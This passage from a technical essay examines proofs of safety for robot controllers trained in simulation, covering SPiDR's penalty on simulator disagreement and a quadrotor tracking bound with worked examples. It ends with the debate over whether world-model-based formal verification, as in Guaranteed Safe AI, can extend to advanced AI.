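In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues prove that a policy is safe on the real robot if it stays within the cost limit in simulation after a large enough penalty is added to account for the true gap between simulation and reality. Nobody can compute that gap without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among its simulators instead. The proof assumes that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of simulated ones and that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. The guarantee therefore still depends on how well the simulators cover the real dynamics. Simulators that all leave out brake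 fade can agree on a stopping distance that is too short, just as the neural networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction.

The experiments with SPiDR are encouraging. As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then tested them in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. SPiDR met the cost limit on both. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. SPiDR's caution also improved the race car's performance, because the policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation drove so fast that it often overshot the target. An earlier robust method, with its default settings, made the four-legged robot fall in most trials, while SPiDR completed all of them.

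These results show that penalising disagreement works better than averaging over it. They can't establish a low failure rate, because even ten trials without a fall show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot's failure rate is at most 26 per cent.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a simulator that is wrong in a known way. They train a quadrotor's policy in a simplified model where the quadrotor takes on any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a low-level controller turns the quadrotor towards that tilt, which takes time. If the policy is safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, it is safe on the full system for the whole run with probability at least

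1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, α is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, β is the error added per unit of change in the command, and D is the total expected change in the commands. L now limits how much a tracking error can alter the distribution of the next state.

Suppose δ is 2.5 per cent, L is 0.01 per degree, the initial error is zero and the commands change by 10 degrees in total. With a sluggish low-level controller, for which α and β are both 0.5, the bound on the probability of safety is 87.5 per cent. With a better one, for which both are 0.1, it is 96.4 per cent. The proof adds up one-step errors as the simulation lemma does, but good tracking makes each error fade, so the total need not grow with the length of the run unless the policy keeps changing its commands. With the sluggish controller, 100 degrees of change make the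 bound useless.

Rabiei and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor whose goal lay on the edge of the safe region. They ran 100 flights for each setting of the low-level controller. Flights failed only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, and these settings also had the largest tracking errors.

The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety but doesn't test the formula. The simulated equations contain no noise, so any difference in tilt gives a total variation of 1 and no finite L exists. The theorem also assumes the simplified model is exactly right about everything except the tilt, so it would not cover a quadrotor whose propellers deliver less thrust than expected.

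### A smaller question about the model

Defenders of proofs can also argue that a proof reduces the question of whether a controller is safe to a question about the model that engineers can check. This argument doesn't depend on gradual degradation. Nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network with a million weights whether the car it controls will ever hit an obstacle. With a proof, engineers only have to find out whether the brakes can decelerate the car at 6 m/s² or more wherever it will drive, and they can measure that on a wet road.

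Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to advanced AI. They propose that developers provide a world model and a formal definition of acceptable outcomes, then use the two to prove that outcomes will be acceptable or to bound the probability of harm. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because developers must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time analysing specific threats. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the proofs concern heavily simplified representations of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software guarantee covered neither the physical landing nor a defective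 transistor. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a monitor can switch to a backup controller if measurements contradict it.

Moving the problem is progress when the new question is easier. It is easier for brakes, but much less clearly so for an AI system that acts among people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible, and suggest that the world model allow for a set of possible behaviours instead. But a wide enough set can rule out every useful action, as it nearly did for the car that allowed for any movement by a pedestrian.
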